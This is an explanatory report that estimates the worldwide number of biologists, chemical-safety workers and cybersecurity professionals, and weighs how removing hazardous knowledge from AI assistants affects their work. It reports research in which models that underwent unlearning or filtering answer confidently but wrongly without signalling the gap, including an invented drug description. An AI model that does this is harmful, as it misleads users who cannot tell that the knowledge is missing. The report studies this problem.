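# How many people work in dual-use biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and how much they use AI assistants

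## Why the number of professional users matters, and how it is counted

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that people need for legitimate work but that could also help someone cause serious harm. Much of it is used routinely in microbiology, chemistry and computer security. AI assistants (general-purpose language models that people use through chat, an application or an agent) learn it from their training text, and some developers now try to keep the most hazardous parts out of their models. This may prevent some misuse, but it also makes the assistants less useful to people whose jobs depend on that knowledge. How much is lost depends on how many such people there are and how often they use AI assistants.

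A microbiologist who develops gene therapies uses viral vectors, which are viruses altered to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, and she has to know which vectors can enter cells that no longer divide. One question in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests this knowledge. The benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, which serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledged that vectors matter for gene therapy, but they included the topic because they judged that wide public access to this knowledge would bring little benefit and could do harm.

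A chemical process-safety engineer planning for a tank rupture needs to know how readily a toxic liquid evaporates, how its vapour travels, what it does to the lungs, and what sets off an unstable compound. The same benchmark's account of chemical weapons covers nearly the same topics: vapour pressure, solubility, density, how a compound injures people, and the stability of explosives. The overlap is almost complete for penetration testers, whom clients pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The benchmark's security questions deal with Metasploit and Mimikatz, which are standard tools for this work, and Li and colleagues used "penetration testing" as one of the keywords specifying what their own method should erase.

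The number of people like these three affects how practical it is to give different users different models. Li and colleagues suggested that a developer could serve a reduced model to everyday users and the full model to approved ones, such as security professionals and virology researchers. A developer could probably vet a few thousand specialists one by one. Vetting several hundred thousand, in dozens of countries, would be much harder, and anyone the scheme missed would have to use the reduced model.

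### Filtering, unlearning and blocking

Removal means either filtering hazardous knowledge out of a model's training data or making the model unlearn it. The developer first chooses removal categories, which are topic areas such as enhancing pathogens.

Data filtering removes documents on hazardous topics from the training data before a model is trained. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist and keeps those with fewer than two. The rest go to a classifier, a small model that scores how likely the text is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the developer discards those that score above a threshold. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final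 one. The version with the classifier still discarded a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients' blood cells, and a forum question about protecting commercial software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter, and they think their false-positive rate was probably high. A developer can set a laxer threshold. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that when a filter against weapons knowledge is too aggressive, the main loss is in harmless chemistry and biology.

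Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. The method in Li and colleagues' first version works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. They recorded the activations for the prompt "You are a novice at" a given topic and for the matching prompt with "an expert", and took the difference as a direction that stands for ignorance of the topic. Further training then minimises a sum of two terms,

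L = L_forget + α · L_retain.

The first term pushes activations on hazardous text in the novice direction. The second keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two. The model lost more knowledge than they wanted, including introductory virology and computer security. They did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were unsure whether the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability. Unlearning is also less durable than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that further training can undo it rapidly, which matters most for models that anyone can download and modify. The term "unlearning" also lacks a strict and consistent definition, which *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists among the field's open problems.

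A newer technique has features of both. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that steers a hazardous topic into a dedicated set of the model's parameters, which the developer can later delete. Filtering produces only a model without the hazardous knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that the newer technique is attractive for professionals because one training run can produce both that model and one that keeps the knowledge, for trusted users.

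Blocking means refusing or stopping an answer that the model could give, often with a separate classifier that screens requests and replies. Anthropic explains that such safeguards do not change what the underlying model knows. A microbiologist who is blocked sees a refusal, so she knows that she has to consult a colleague or the literature, and she can complain. If the developer has instead removed the knowledge from the model, she may get a worse answer without being told.

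The evidence for that silent failure comes from small research models. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, put hazardous-biology questions to models after unlearning and counted how often each one declined or expressed uncertainty. With RMU, a widely used method that grew out of Li and colleagues' work, the share was 1.36%. It was 1.85% for the original model, which still had the knowledge, so unlearning had removed the knowledge without making the model more likely to decline or express uncertainty. Asked about Vioxx, a withdrawn painkiller, an RMU model invented a description. Filtering can have the same effect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from training data as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, and one resulting model answered a question about dry lips with a fluent warning about cancer.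 *BLADE* (2026) points out that a plausible wrong answer can mislead people, whereas an obviously empty one would at least show that something is missing.

Developers can narrow this gap, but users currently can't count on a warning that a topic has been removed. After a short round of extra training by Gu and colleagues, an RMU model declined about 61% of questions on the removed topics, but only 45% when they asked a second time. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. Models that had never seen medical words learned to do this about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model. Models whose training data had been filtered by whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

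A company that blocks requests can count its refusals, but when a model answers badly after removal there is no refusal to count, so the number of affected questions has to be estimated.

### The six factors

An affected question is a legitimate question that a model answers materially worse because of removal. The weekly number is a product of six factors:

Affected questions per week = N × t × u × q × h × d

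| Factor | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it | How well measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | People employed in the occupation | Official statistics, modelled workforce estimates | Fairly well for some occupations |
| t | Share whose work touches hazardous topics | Licence registers, laboratory counts | In part |
| u | Share of those who use AI assistants | Surveys | Often, under differing definitions |
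| q | Questions per user per week | AI companies' usage records | Hardly, by profession |
| h | Share of those questions in a removal category | Usage records, including flag rates (the share of requests that a blocking classifier marks as hazardous) | Hardly |
| d | Share of these answered materially worse after removal | Experiments that compare models with and without removal | On test questions, hardly on real ones |

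As an example with invented numbers, suppose an occupation employs 1,000,000 people (N) and 10% of them do work that touches hazardous topics (t). If half of those 100,000 people use AI assistants (u) and each asks 20 questions a week (q), they ask 1,000,000 questions a week in total. If 5% of the questions fall in a removal category (h) and the model gives materially worse answers to 40% of those (d), removal affects 20,000 questions a week. That is 2% of what these users ask, or on average one affected question per user every two and a half weeks.

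Each factor applies only to the people or questions left after the earlier factors. The u in the formula is therefore the adoption rate among people who work on hazardous topics, which may differ from the rate in a survey of all biologists. Errors in the factors also multiply, so if each of the six could be half or double its central value, the product could be up to 64 times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical combined error would be a factor of about 5.5 (two to the power of the square root of six). A careful count of N would make the total only slightly more accurate while q, h and d stay this uncertain.

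The factor h depends on what a developer decides to remove, so it differs between models for the same user. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the training data of these two downloadable models for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. This filter probably affects the penetration tester little. Li and colleagues' unlearning would affect him much more, but it did not target the process-safety engineer's chemistry, whereas Chen and colleagues included chemical weapons in their filter. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a developer has removed. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. A filter can also remove more than the name of its category suggests, as the discarded paper on Crohn's disease shows, so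 an estimate of h has to include questions about harmless material that an imprecise filter removes.

The factor d depends on the removal method and on whether the model can search the web, so a value measured in one setting does not carry over to another. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions on the removed topics well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. An assistant with web search may therefore recover part of what filtering removed, at least when the answer is public and the model searches for it. In their tests of circuit-breaking, a technique that scrambles a trained model's processing of hazardous text, supplying the abstract helped much less.

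### Counting people and counting users

N can be either a headcount or a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). Headcount is the number of people doing a kind of work, however much of their time it takes. FTEs express working time as a number of full-time jobs, so two half-time researchers count as one. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the rich countries' common guide to research statistics, defines both for research and development staff. It also separates employees from external contributors, whom a count of a laboratory's payroll would leave out.

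The formula needs headcount because q is the number of questions per person. A university virologist who teaches for half the week is one potential user but half a full-time equivalent (FTE). If the million people in the invented example spend on average 60% of their time on the work in question, official tables in FTE show 600,000. Anyone who mistakes that figure for a headcount gets 12,000 affected questions instead of 20,000. The mistake is easy to make in Europe, where the most recent figure is often in FTE. According to Eurostat, EU member states report research staff in FTE every year, while most other breakdowns appear every two years. Headcount also has a drawback, since a person who does such work a few days a year counts in full. That person presumably asks few questions about it, so the average q should be correspondingly lower.

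An adoption rate is the share of a group who say they use AI, as the survey defines use. That definition can matter as much as the group. Someone who tried an assistant once, in 2023, counts as a user if the survey asks about "ever" using AI, but not if it asks about "weekly" or "daily" use. Biologists also use specialised AI models that are not assistants, such as Evo 2 for genomes and ESM3-open for proteins. A survey that asks only about "AI tools" combines the two kinds of use.

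Suppose that of the 100,000 specialists in the example, 80% have ever used an assistant, 50% use one weekly and 20% use one daily. The weekly users ask 20 questions each, a million in total, and the others ask almost none. An analyst who takes the "ever" rate from one survey and the 20 questions from another source gets 1.6 million. With the "daily" rate, the result is 400,000, a quarter as many, although nobody's behaviour has changed. To avoid this error, u and q have to describe the same group of users. If u counts everyone who has ever tried an assistant, q is 12.5 questions per person, and the total is again a million.

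## Life scientists and chemical-safety workers in official statistics

The first factor in the formula, N, is the number of people employed in an occupation. For life science and chemistry, it can come from labour surveys, which sort workers by job, or from research surveys, which count people who do research. These groups overlap only partly. A hospital microbiologist who identifies bacteria in patients' samples appears in the labour survey but not among researchers. A doctoral student in virology who lives on a fellowship counts as a researcher but is missing from the labour survey, because she has no employer to report her job.

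### How a worker gets an occupation code

The United States publishes figures for about 830 occupations, including microbiologists, based on a survey of employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the bureau and state agencies contact between 186,000 and 189,000 workplaces each May and November. Each annual estimate combines six of these rounds, or about 1.1 million workplaces over three years. About two-thirds of the workplaces respond. For each of the others, the bureau estimates staffing from responding workplaces, usually ten, that are similar in industry, area, ownership and size.

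Each employee has one code in the Standard Occupational Classification, a government list that groups workers by what they do rather than what they studied. A virologist who runs a research department may therefore count as a natural sciences manager.

Full-time and part-time employees each count as one, so the figures are close to the headcount that the formula needs. However, the bureau notes in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that employment is a count of jobs, and one person can hold two. The employer survey also leaves out the self-employed, such as independent safety consultants, as well as partners in unincorporated firms and military occupations, such as uniformed army microbiologists.

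The figures for microbiologists show roughly how precise such counts are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey estimated 19,710 in May 2022, 21,540 in May 2023 and, most recently, 18,940 in May 2025. The 2023 estimate has a relative standard error of 3.1%, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 20,200 to 22,900. The bureau bases its projections on a separate series that also includes the self-employed. The bureau's *Microbiologists* lists 20,700 jobs in that series for 2024, and the 2025 figure is 20,100. The gap is similar for "biological scientists, all other", a residual code that includes many molecular biologists and geneticists. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, which draws on the projections, lists 59,600, compared with 55,850 in the employer survey. Using the wrong series therefore causes an error of 6% or 7%, which is small compared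 with the uncertainty in the other factors.

### Life science in the United States

A narrow count would include only microbiologists, and a broad one would add everyone who works in a biological or medical laboratory. The figures below are for May 2025.

| Occupation | US jobs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Microbiologists | 18,940 | 18,940 |
| Epidemiologists | 12,090 | 31,030 |
| Biochemists and biophysicists | 33,830 | 64,860 |
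| Medical scientists, except epidemiologists | 172,340 | 237,200 |
| Biological scientists, all other | 55,850 | 293,050 |
| Biological technicians | 69,620 | 362,670 |

The occupational code for microbiologists includes virologists, bacteriologists, mycologists (who study fungi) and industrial microbiologists (who use microbes in manufacturing). About 27% of microbiologists work for research and development firms, 20% for government, 15% for drug manufacturers and 8% for testing laboratories. Many never handle a dangerous pathogen. Although the code covers a narrow discipline, it still includes many more people than those whose questions fall in a removal category.

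Epidemiologists investigate the patterns and causes of disease. They need to know how a pathogen spreads and how deadly it is, but rarely how to grow or alter it, so a filter aimed at laboratory methods would probably affect them less than it would affect virologists. Biochemists are harder to classify because some design proteins or viral vectors, while others study plant metabolism.

Medical scientists are the largest addition in the table and make up almost half of the final total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes their work as research aimed at improving human health, which covers both developing a gene therapy and running trials of a blood-pressure drug. The microbiologist from the earlier example, who develops gene therapies, could be counted under this code, under "biochemists" or under "microbiologists", depending on how her employer describes the job. Leaving medical scientists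 out of the count would miss many people like her, but including them adds a large number who will never ask a question that removal affects.

Technicians belong in the broad count because they do much of the practical work, such as setting up experiments and maintaining equipment and cultures. A question about a failed procedure may well come from a technician rather than the scientist in charge.

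The bureau's full category of life scientists covers 386,900 jobs, excluding technicians. It also includes zoologists, foresters, and food, animal and soil scientists. Most of them have little to do with dangerous biology, but their relevance depends on which categories of knowledge the developer removes. If a developer removed knowledge of crop diseases, for instance, the 15,730 soil and plant scientists would matter more than the epidemiologists.

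### Chemistry and chemical safety in the United States

For chemistry the same procedure gives a total of similar size.

| Occupation | US jobs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 82,770 | 82,770 |
| Chemical engineers | 21,070 | 103,840 |
| Chemical technicians | 57,540 | 161,380 |
| Occupational health and safety specialists | 140,610 | 301,990 |
| Occupational health and safety technicians | 30,590 | 332,580 |
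| Health and safety engineers | 21,450 | 354,030 |

The categories in the running total are less clear-cut than they appear, because "chemical safety" is not an occupation in these statistics. A process-safety engineer who plans for tank ruptures could be counted as a chemical engineer, a health and safety engineer or an occupational health and safety specialist. If she works for a county rather than a factory, she could be counted among the 13,500 emergency management directors or the 89,250 environmental scientists. Workers who remove hazardous materials have their own code, but it is listed under the construction trades, and much of their work involves asbestos and lead.

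The codes also contain many people whose work has nothing to do with toxic chemicals. An occupational health and safety specialist may spend the year on falls, noise and lifting injuries. These specialists are the largest group in the table, but probably have the smallest share of relevant questions per person. Nearly all chemists handle hazardous substances, but in most jobs these are ordinary solvents and acids, and no developer has a reason to remove information about them.

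The chemical-safety workers who routinely need to know how toxic vapours travel and what sets off an unstable compound are part of a total of about 350,000, and occupation codes don't separate them from the rest. For biology, licence registers for dangerous pathogens narrow the group further. The problem is smaller in computer security because information security analysts have their own code.

### Virologists who count as professors or doctors

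Occupation codes for scientists miss some of the people with the most specialised knowledge. A virology professor usually counts as a postsecondary teacher, because the classification puts people who both teach and do research under teaching. The United States has 50,190 postsecondary teachers of biological science, 19,980 of chemistry and 221,270 of "health specialties", a code for the faculties of medical, dental, veterinary and similar schools. State universities and colleges employ only 7% of those classified as microbiologists, or about 1,400 people, which is far too few to include the country's academic microbiologists.

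Counts of life scientists also leave out physicians and veterinarians who do research. An infectious-disease physician who runs a laboratory is counted under "physicians", which covers 754,760 jobs, and a veterinarian who studies avian influenza is counted as one of 83,900 veterinarians.

If one biology teacher in ten and one health-specialties teacher in twenty did research on microbes, including them would add about 16,000 people to the narrow count of 18,940 microbiologists, nearly doubling it. Adding every biology teacher to the broad count of 362,670 scientists and technicians would raise it by only 14%.

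These counts also omit graduate students. Those with a university job may appear as teaching assistants, an occupation code that covers 164,090 postsecondary jobs across all subjects, and those on fellowships do not appear at all. The omission matters because doctoral students do much of the bench work in academic laboratories and probably use AI assistants at least as much as their supervisors do.

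### How many researchers there are in the world

Research surveys include professors and students. UNESCO's Institute for Statistics collects the results from national governments and follows the definitions in the OECD's *Frascati Manual*. Researchers are "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge", products, processes or methods, together with the people who manage such projects, according to Our World in Data, which republishes the institute's figures. Master's and doctoral students count as researchers if they take part in research and development. Technicians are counted in a separate series, *Technicians in R&D (per million people)*. Researchers and technicians both belong to a wider category, R&D personnel, which also includes the managers, administrators and clerical staff who directly serve a research project, but not a laboratory's cleaners or security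 guards.

The UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* gives the latest world figure as a rate: 1,486 full-time-equivalent researchers per million inhabitants in 2023. With a world population of about 8.09 billion in that year, the total is

1,486 × 8,090 ≈ 12.0 million full-time equivalents (FTEs).

The number grew by 4.4% a year from 2015 to 2023. If that pace has continued, it reached about 13.7 million in 2026 (12.0 × 1.044³).

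Few sources give a worldwide ratio of people to FTEs, but *How many researchers are there in the world?* (2021), by Ayan, Haak and Ginther, estimates that all R&D personnel amount to 35.0 million people and 23.2 million FTEs, or about 1.5 people per FTE. At that ratio, 12.0 million FTE researchers are about 18 million people.

Researchers are unevenly distributed across the world. In 2023, Europe and Northern America had 41.0% of them and Eastern and South-Eastern Asia (which includes China) had 41.2%, or about 4.9 million full-time equivalents each. Europe and Northern America had 4,358 researchers per million inhabitants, compared with 2,100 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, 353 in Central and Southern Asia (which includes India) and 88 in Sub-Saharan Africa.

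### Whether the official figure is an undercount

Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2023), in *How many people in the world do research and development?*, argue that UNESCO's numbers are too low. They call an older total of 7.8 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2013 "surely an undercount". They say it represents employers' reports from the G20 countries, which are only a tenth of the world's countries, although universities in more than 160 countries award doctorates.

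The missing countries have few researchers, which weakens this argument. Latin America, the Middle East and Africa together have 1.1 million (8%) of the 14.3 million FTE R&D personnel in Ayan and colleagues' data for 105 countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 1.2 billion people, so its official rate of 88 researchers per million amounts to roughly 100,000 researchers. If the true rate were ten times higher, the world total would rise by about a million.

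Their other objections, about how countries count R&D personnel, are stronger. The UNESCO figure for the US was an extrapolation from a baseline about 20 years old. Employers' reports also miss people who do research without a research job title, particularly since the definition of research widened in 2015. To estimate how many, Ayan and colleagues used the National Survey of College Graduates, in which the US Census Bureau asks individuals what they do at work. In 2017 about 3.4 million graduates named research or development as their primary activity and 6.1 million as their secondary one. Another 11.3 million spent at least a tenth of their working time on it.

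To compare these answers with UNESCO's figure, Ayan and colleagues converted them into FTEs. A full-time worker whose primary activity was research counted as 1, one whose secondary activity was research as 0.25, and one who merely did some research as 0.1. Part-time workers got lower weights. The total was 5.65 million FTEs, 2.6 times UNESCO's 2.16 million.

Much of that gap depends on the weights given to people who do research on the side, who account for 2.4 million FTEs. Counting only people who named research as their primary activity gives 3.2 million, about 1.5 times the official figure. This larger group may also overlap little with dual-use biology and chemistry. Among those whose primary activity was research, over half had no degree above a bachelor's, two-thirds worked in business, and 6.8% were writers, editors, press staff or historians. Engineers, programmers and general managers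 were among the largest occupations.

Ayan and colleagues then extended the US pattern to other countries, based on how many people in each have completed higher education. They estimated 23.2 million full-time-equivalent R&D personnel, 62% above the official 14.3 million, and 97 million people including those who do research as a secondary activity. They call the exercise a thought experiment. The method assumes that graduates in Brazil or India do research about as often as graduates in the United States, which is unlikely in countries that spend much less on research. Central and Southern Asia, for example, spends 0.55% of GDP on R&D, compared with a world average of 1.92%.

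The official total is therefore probably too low. The American evidence suggests a shortfall of about a third for people whose main work is research. It is not known whether other countries miss as many, since their baselines may be more recent than the American one was. The 97 million figure is of little use for estimating N because it consists mostly of people who do research occasionally, in any field.

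### From the United States to the world

National counts of microbiologists cannot simply be added up to a world total, because the usual occupation codes outside the United States are too coarse. Most countries follow or adapt the International Standard Classification of Occupations, maintained by the International Labour Organization, which groups microbiologists and biochemists with botanists and zoologists. A European labour survey that uses these codes can give the number of biologists in the broad sense, but it cannot separate virologists from botanists. Chemists and chemical engineers have their own groups, while safety staff fall into several.

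One way to estimate world totals is to divide the US figures by the country's share of the world's research workforce. In the 2014 to 2018 averages that Ayan and colleagues used, the United States had 2,163,950 of 14,303,153 full-time-equivalent R&D personnel, or 15.1%. If it has the same share of the world's microbiologists, the world has 6.6 times as many as the United States.

This multiplier is probably too low, for two reasons. First, research has grown faster in Asia since then, and the share of Europe and Northern America fell from 46.1% in 2015 to 41.0% in 2023. If the US share fell in proportion, it is now about 13.5%, and the multiplier is 7.4. Second, the 15.1% is a share of FTEs, whereas the US occupation figures are close to headcounts. Ayan and colleagues estimate that one FTE corresponds to 1.7 people in Asia and the Pacific but only 1.1 in North America. Measured in people,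 the US share for 2014 to 2018 was about 11%. With both corrections, the US share is just under 10%, and the multiplier is about 10.

| US occupations included | US jobs | World, at 6.6 times | World, at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiologists | 18,940 | 125,000 | 190,000 |
| Plus epidemiologists and biochemists | 64,860 | 430,000 | 650,000 |
| Plus medical and other biological scientists | 293,050 | 1.9 million | 2.9 million |
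| Plus biological technicians | 362,670 | 2.4 million | 3.6 million |
| Chemists and chemical engineers | 103,840 | 690,000 | 1.0 million |
| Plus chemical technicians | 161,380 | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |

All these results assume that other countries divide their research workforce among fields as the United States does. That is doubtful for life science, because the United States spends unusually heavily on it. If biologists make up a smaller share of researchers in China than in the United States, the right multiplier for microbiologists is lower than the one for all researchers. The right multiplier for chemists could be higher, since much of the world's chemical industry is in Asia.

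The alternative is to start from the world total of researchers and take the share who work in life science. This avoids any assumption about the United States and includes professors and students. But the standard statistics sort researchers into only six fields: natural sciences, engineering and technology, medical and health sciences, agricultural sciences, social sciences, and humanities and the arts. Natural sciences include physics, mathematics and computing as well as chemistry and biology, which covers virology. Medical and health sciences include nursing and public health as well as research on infectious diseases. Even accurate figures for all six fields are therefore not enough to work out how many of a country's researchers are life scientists.

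The calculation therefore has to assume what share of researchers are life scientists. One percent of the world's researchers is 120,000 FTEs, or about 180,000 people. A 10% share would mean 1.8 million life scientists, and a 25% share would mean 4.5 million. The comparable figure in the table, which excludes technicians, is 1.9 to 2.9 million, or about 11% to 16% of all researchers.

The two approaches agree at the lower end and differ by more than half at the upper end. Part of the difference comes from who is counted. Research statistics include the professors and doctoral students whom occupation codes put elsewhere or leave out, but they omit microbiologists in hospitals, breweries and water companies who do no research. A central figure of about 3 million life scientists, with a plausible range of 2 to 4.5 million, is consistent with both approaches. Technicians would add roughly 500,000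 to 700,000 if the American ratio of technicians to scientists holds in other countries.

Field shares don't help estimate the number of microbiologists, a narrower group. The only available estimate is the scaled US figure of 125,000 to 190,000, which omits most academics. If including academics nearly doubles the count elsewhere too, as in the example above, perhaps 230,000 to 350,000 people worldwide work mainly on microbes.

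A country's need for safety specialists depends on its factories, mines and building sites rather than its researchers, so scaling by research share makes little sense for them. Multiplying the 140,610 American specialists by 6.6 would give about 930,000 worldwide. According to the UN Statistics Division, 13.7% of the world's workers were in manufacturing in 2024. That is about 480 million of the roughly 3.5 billion people in work, compared with fewer than 13 million in the United States. If every country had as many safety specialists per factory worker as the United States, the world would have more than 5 million.

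The higher figure is almost certainly too high, since poorer countries enforce safety rules less strictly and many of their factories are small workshops with no safety staff. The lower figure may be too low, because it doesn't account for how much of the world's industry is outside the countries that do most of the research. N for chemical-safety specialists is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than five, even before accounting for how many of them work with toxic or explosive chemicals.

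## Estimates of the cybersecurity workforce

The most widely quoted estimate of the cybersecurity workforce is 5.5 million people worldwide in 2024, from ISC2 (2024), a membership organisation that certifies security professionals. That is nearly twice the central estimate for the world's life scientists. But the figure comes from a model, covers only 18 countries, and probably includes many people who work on security for only part of the week.

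### How ISC2 arrives at 5.5 million

ISC2 begins with the United States, where it has its largest sample and the best outside data. ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) combines three kinds of estimate to produce the US figure.

In April and May 2024, ISC2 and the research company Forrester surveyed 15,852 people responsible for security at their workplaces. To estimate a country's cybersecurity workforce, ISC2 multiplies the average number of security staff in organisations of each size class by the government's count of organisations in that class, then adds the results. With invented numbers, if companies with 500 to 999 employees had six security staff on average and the country had 20,000 such companies, they would account for 120,000 people.

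Even a slight error per small firm can distort this total because there are so many of them. The United States has more than five million firms with fewer than 20 employees, so an error of 0.1 workers per firm would change the total by more than half a million. The survey covers these firms poorly, because only about 6% of its respondents worked in organisations that small and it could not include firms where nobody is responsible for security.

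For the second kind of estimate, ISC2 takes other organisations' figures for related groups, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of information security analysts, and adjusts them to fit its own wider definition. For the third, it projects its estimates from previous years forward. ISC2 says that combining these kinds of estimate prevents any single number from influencing the result too much. However, the projections add little new evidence and can repeat errors from earlier estimates.

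Most other countries have no reliable outside estimate, so ISC2 derives a substitute from the US baseline. It takes its counts of firms mainly from the OECD. A country's estimate can depend on very few local responses. Brazil and Mexico each supplied about 1% of the respondents, or roughly 160 people, but ISC2 estimated their workforces at 752,407 and 521,505. Together, these make up 23% of the world total and nearly equal the US estimate of 1,298,804.

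Many of the survey's respondents also worked on security only part of the time. Only 19% spent the whole working week on it, and 14% spent less than a quarter of the week. Three years earlier, everyone in ISC2's sample spent at least a quarter of their time on security tasks, according to Security Magazine's *Closing the cybersecurity workforce gap* (2021). If the workforce resembles the 2024 sample, its members spend on average about 63% of their time on security, and 5.5 million people amount to roughly 3.4 million full-time equivalents. Headcount is still the right measure for the formula, but people who spend little time on security, such as an IT manager who checks the firewall once a week, will ask few questions about attacks.

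### The missing countries

ISC2 left China and India out of its workforce estimate because it found no reliable secondary sources for them. Other countries seem to be missing too, because ISC2's published figures for 18 countries add up to 5,457,173, the same as the sum of its five regional totals. The "Latin America" total covers only Brazil and Mexico, and the "Europe" total covers six countries, without Italy or Poland. The 18 countries have about 1.6 billion people, a fifth of the world's population.

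By ISC2's count, the United States has about 3,800 security workers per million inhabitants. China and India together have about 2.9 billion people, and would add 1.1 million workers at a tenth of the US rate or 2.8 million at a quarter. The remaining countries have about 3.6 billion people and would add another 1.4 million at a tenth of the US rate. The world total on ISC2's definition would then be 8 to 10 million. The fractions of the US rate used here are guesses, since ISC2's figures range from about 110 workers per million inhabitants in Nigeria to more than 10,000 in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

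Changes in coverage also complicate comparisons over time. ISC2 estimated the 2019 workforce at 2.8 million, including 804,700 in the United States, according to Security Magazine's *Cybersecurity Workforce Needs to Grow 145% to Close Skills Gap* (2019). By 2024 the US figure had grown by 61%, while the figure for all other countries had more than doubled, from 2.0 to 4.2 million. Some of the increase outside the United States may come from countries that ISC2 added to its list.

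### People wanted and people working

News reports often quote a second number from ISC2, the "workforce gap", which was 4.8 million in 2024. This is the number of additional people organisations would need to be properly secure, according to the survey's participants. It is not a count of vacancies, and ISC2 points out that the gap stays the same when employers lack the money to hire. N excludes the gap because it does not count people who already work in cybersecurity.

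ISC2 also adds the workforce and the gap together to get 10.2 million people "needed", but the workforce figure excludes China and India, while the gap includes 3.1 million people for those two countries, about two-thirds of its total. ISC2's formula for the gap is demand minus the current workforce, so ISC2 must have used some working figure for the two countries' workforces or calculated their gap in another way.

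Estimates of the shortage differ even for the United States. ISC2 estimated it at 504,307 workers in 2024. That June, CompTIA's *Cybersecurity career opportunities outpace supply, new CyberSeek data reveals* (2024) estimated that 225,200 more workers were needed. CyberSeek is a database of the US security job market. CompTIA, which certifies IT workers, runs it with the labour-data company Lightcast and a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

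ISC2 has since stopped estimating the gap. It explains in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) that its respondents now consider a lack of skills a more serious problem than a lack of staff. That study surveyed 16,029 people but does not estimate the size of the workforce either. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared, so 5.5 million is apparently still ISC2's latest workforce estimate.

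### The range for the United States

Official statistics support a much wider range of estimates than the figures from ISC2 and CyberSeek suggest. In May 2024, the *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* put the US cybersecurity workforce at between 164,000 and 3,492,000 people, a 21-fold range. The research institute RTI International wrote the report for the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US agency for statistics on science and its workforce.

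RTI's researchers searched official job descriptions for security tasks and skills and chose nine occupation codes. They called information security analysts the "key" occupation because these analysts work explicitly on security. The other eight are "core" occupations, in which security may be a primary or secondary part of the job. The researchers then looked up the codes in 2022 data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers and the Census Bureau's survey of households, the American Community Survey.

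| Occupation | Employer survey | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts (key) | 163,690 | 192,015 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 533,220 | 650,836 |
| Computer systems analysts | 505,210 | 615,002 |
| Computer occupations, all other | 416,320 | 848,431 |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 325,930 | 235,370 |
| Computer network architects | 173,920 | 111,969 |
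| Computer support specialists | 168,920 | 696,517 |
| Database administrators and architects (two codes) | 142,990 | 142,071 |
| Total | 2,430,200 | 3,492,211 |

The lowest published estimate comes from the employer survey and the highest from the household survey. Within a single survey the range is somewhat narrower, 15-fold for employers and 18-fold for households. Support specialists account for half of the difference between the two surveys' totals, probably because the household survey's category also includes help-desk staff, while the employer survey's figure covers only network support.

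NCSES acknowledges that the lower figure is probably too low and the upper one too high. Most database administrators do some security work, such as controlling who can read which records, but few would call it their profession.

A more serious flaw for the present purpose is that the lower figure leaves out some of the people whom removal would affect most, including penetration testers. Information security analysts have their own code, but the classification places penetration testers, digital forensics analysts and information security engineers under "computer occupations, all other", and there is no separate headcount for any of these three specialities.

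The commercial estimates fall between the two extremes. For 2023, CyberSeek counted 1.18 million US security workers and ISC2 counted 1.34 million. Those totals are equivalent to all the information security analysts in the employer survey plus about half of the workers in the other eight codes. CyberSeek (2025) defines the workforce by job titles, skills and credentials taken from job postings and social profiles.

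The two figures differ by only 14%, although one comes largely from a survey and the other from online job data. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because neither organisation publishes enough of its data and methods for outsiders to repeat the calculation. Each also had to decide how much security work makes someone a security worker, and they may have chosen similar thresholds.

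### A check against British figures

ISC2's estimates are easier to check for the UK, because the government makes its own. ISC2 put the UK's security workforce at 349,360 in 2024. The government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* gives about 143,000, covering both firms that sell security services and security staff in the rest of the economy. ISC2's figure is about 2.4 times as large.

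The government's researchers start from the previous year's total (136,800), add new entrants and subtract people who leave. About 6,000 graduates, 2,500 people from certification and private training, and 600 apprentices join the workforce each year. Like ISC2's projections, this method carries over any error in the starting figure.

The estimate from the UK's official household survey is lower still, at 83,700 people in the occupation of cybersecurity professional by June 2025, up from 28,500 in 2021. These figures come from *UK cyber security jobs have almost tripled since 2021* (2026), an analysis by Socura, a company that sells security services. The government's series grew by only 2% in 2022 and 5% in 2024, so the near-tripling may partly reflect changes in how people describe their jobs or how the survey classifies them.

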